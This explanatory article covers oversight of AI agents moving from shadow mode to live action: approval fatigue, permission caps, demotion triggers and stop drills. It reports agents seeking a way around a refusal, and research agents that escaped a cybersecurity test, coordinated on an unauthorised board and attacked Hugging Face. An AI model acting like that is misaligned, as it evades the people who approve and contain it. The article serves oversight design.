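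A second trial at Penda shows that a tool's accuracy and its benefit can differ widely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

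Patients did about equally well in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. Adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians got no incentives to use the tool. Because the tool was switched off in the control group, Agweyu and colleagues couldn't compare alert rates between the two groups.

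The strict version of Joshi and colleagues' argument is hard to follow in practice here. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and a newer model might replace the tool before such a trial ended. Operators sometimes have only intermediate measures to go on, but some of these are worse than none. In the first Penda study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), probably because they got the medicines they wanted. A clinic that tuned its tool to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore encourage inappropriate prescriptions.

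Treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm even in a silent trial, as in the septic shock example. The effect is stronger when staff see useful alerts and act on them. For example, 200 of every 1,000 flagged patients might deteriorate in the silent arm, but only 120 in the visible arm. An operator with no silent arm for comparison might conclude that the model was getting worse and withdraw an alert that was preventing deterioration in 80 of every 1,000 flagged patients.

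### Action after approval

When an agent can act only after somebody approves, the operator relies on that person to catch mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

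The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers with their own code to protect. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But people did poorly in a separate experiment too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 they saw that went beyond the agent's task, and rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less.

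Approval adds little protection when approvers catch only 13.6% of mistakes. If the refund agent made 16 mistakes a day, they would catch about two. The limits meant for independent action, including the caps on each refund and on the daily total and the one-hour hold, should therefore apply from the first approved action.

A person approving an action can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. For a refund, the approver should see the amount, the card, any earlier compensation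 and the time left to cancel.

Asking less often may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as limited. In its model, a system that refers 500 actions a day to one person can be less safe than one that refers five. This result has not been tested in an experiment on people, but it is consistent with Anthropic's figures for long sessions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

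People may refuse fewer actions and still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Operators should count interruptions and corrections, and plant wrong proposals to measure directly how often people catch them.

This step also shows how the agent reacts to a refusal, since refusals never happen in shadow mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for another way after a refusal. If an approver rejects an $18 refund and the agent then proposes an $18 voucher, the voucher may be a sensible compromise or a way around the decision. A reviewer should read every case that continues after a refusal.

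### Limited action

Once the agent acts alone, the operator can see how the world responds to its actions. The shop's staff take a day to pay a small refund, and the agent takes 40 seconds. Customers may notice, and some who wouldn't have bothered to complain may start to. If claims rise from 400 to 440 a day and the extra ones average $12, they cost $480 a day, which cancels out everything the agent saves in handling costs. This could happen even if every decision is correct under the refund policy.

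To measure this, the shop can randomly assign customers to the agent or to staff for several months and compare how often each group claims. If word spreads that refunds are easy, though, claims will rise in both groups. Comparing whole regions would reduce this problem. Payment disputes also take time to arrive, so a first month without any shows little about how many will follow.

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring whether the agent hands over the right cases and how much work people still have to do. The shop should count handovers and review a random sample of the cases the agent kept, because a low handover rate can mean that the agent is capable or that it misses cases it should hand over. The time it takes to discover a mistake also matters, because if staff usually find wrong refunds after three hours, a one-hour hold will usually end before they find them.

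It makes sense to widen one limit at a time. Ngo, Tian and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) that the possible harm generally grows with the scope of a tool's permissions. If the shop raises the limit to $50 and lets the agent pay other cards in the same week, and fraud then rises, the shop won't know which change caused it.

### The order of promotion for coupled agents

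When agents are coupled, an operator also has to decide which ones go live together. No published comparison of the possible orders seems to exist, so the operator has to choose by reasoning about what can be learned from each order.

| Order | Evidence | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | How each new live agent affects a team that otherwise stays the same | People beside it cover for its faults, so the next promotion starts from a flattering record |
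| In pairs | How two agents respond to each other's real actions | A joint failure happens for real, and a third agent may still upset the pair |
| All together in a small area | How the whole team adapts with little human help | One fault can spread to every agent in the area, and its origin is hard to trace |

Letting agents go live one at a time makes a bad promotion easiest to reverse, but the cause of a problem can still be unclear. Suppose the shop tries every combination of live and shadow mode for its two warehouse agents, runs each for several weeks, and counts the pallets that arrive late.

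| Live agents | Late pallets per week |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| North only | 8 |
| South only | 7 |
| Both | 14 |

Each agent alone does better than the planner it replaces, with 2 fewer late pallets for north and 3 fewer for south. If these effects added up, there would be 5 late pallets with both agents live. There are 14, and the other 9 come from how the agents work together. An operator who promoted north and then south would see only that late pallets went from 10 to 8 to 14, and would probably blame the south agent. The "south only" weeks show that the agents' coordination needs fixing.

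Testing every pair of agents takes too long in a large team, since ten agents form 45 pairs. The shared ledger from the shadow run shows which pairs affect the same stock or customers, and only those need a joint trial.

A small area limits the damage while the whole team adapts, provided that the agents can't shift problems outside it. If one depot's agents can pass their surplus to a neighbouring depot run by people, the trial will look good while the neighbour's results get worse. Operators should therefore measure the neighbours' results too.

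One area can also succeed by luck. If the shop has 12 depots, it can randomly choose six to go live and keep the others in shadow mode. If the agents made no difference, the chance that every live depot would outperform every shadow depot is 1 in 924. With four depots, two of them live, the chance is 1 in 6.

For most teams, the sensible order is to promote loosely coupled agents one at a time, test closely coupled ones in pairs, and then run the whole team in one small area before extending it. Each stage should last long enough for the behavior of both agents and people to change. In the Penda study, visible alerts had a very different effect in the second month than in the first.

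### Taking permission back

The owner should set the triggers for demotion on the day of promotion, before there are any mistakes to excuse. The refund agent's triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes | Five in a calendar month | Refunds return to shadow mode |
| An action outside the limits | One | All live agents stop, because a control has failed |
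| Conflicts with another agent | More than 0.5% of shared cases | The most recently promoted agent returns to shadow mode |
| Claims, compared with customers whom staff serve | 10% higher for a month | The daily cap halves while staff investigate |
| Loss of the log or the monitor | 15 minutes | Actions pause |
| New model, prompt, tool or teammate | Any | The affected actions return to shadow mode |

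The threshold for serious mistakes has to allow for chance. At 12,000 refunds a month, an agent that makes one serious mistake in 8,000 will average 1.5 a month and has about a 2% chance of reaching five. An agent that makes one serious mistake in 1,000 will average 12 and is 99% likely to reach five. If staff notice only half of the mistakes, the chance that they count five from the second agent falls to 71%, so the threshold would need to be lower.

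The response to a trigger needs as much thought as the trigger itself. Anthropic's automated check hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This rule is clear and fixed in advance, but Anthropic's own figures suggest that a tired user will approve nearly anything. A serious trigger should return the agent to shadow mode, with people doing the work themselves, rather than just require approval for its actions. For smaller problems, the owner can narrow the class of actions allowed or lower a cap.

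Demotion also requires people who can still do the job. At three minutes each, 400 refunds a day take 20 hours of work. If the shop has moved those employees elsewhere, its owner will hesitate to demote the agent because customers would go unpaid. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that relying on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills.

#### The stop drill

A written right to stop an agent is worth little until somebody has tested it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost access and are taking no further action. It says the agents must be tested as a team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately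 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and some 700 took part in the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing them one at a time would not have shown what they could do together.

For the shop, a drill could go like this:

1. On a busy day, the owner tells every live agent to stop, without warning the team that runs them.
2. An engineer checks the payment, email and warehouse systems for anything that happens after the order, including scheduled jobs and work by helper agents.
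3. The engineer cancels the agents' keys and tries to use them. This tests the control that matters if an agent ignores the order.
4. Staff take over the unfinished cases, and somebody times how long it takes.

The fourth step often involves more than finishing a queue. The shop's agents reserve an order before compensating the customer, so a stopped agent may leave orders that nobody else can work on. It may also have refunded a customer without sending a message to explain why. The shop should also practise stopping one agent while the others continue, because they might wait for its replies or take over its work.

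After demoting an agent, operators should check its settings, and check them again after every software update. During the second Penda trial, a configuration error briefly switched on the tool for some clinicians who were supposed to work without it. The same kind of error could give a demoted agent its permissions back.

#### A shadow copy after promotion

After promoting the agent, the shop can keep sending a random 5% of small refund requests to staff, while the agent records what it would have done. These 20 cases a day let the shop compare the agent with people on current requests, keep staff in practice and provide a baseline for the trigger on claims. A month's 600 cases are far too few to detect rare disasters, but enough to detect a fall in the agent's accuracy from 96% to 90%. Running a silent copy of the agent on the cases the live agent handles would be much less useful, since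 the two would mostly agree.

When the vendor releases a new model, the new version can run in shadow mode on all requests while the old version continues to pay refunds. The old version may stay live only if nothing about it has changed. If the vendor withdraws the old model first, staff have to go back to handling refunds until the new version has earned permission to pay them.
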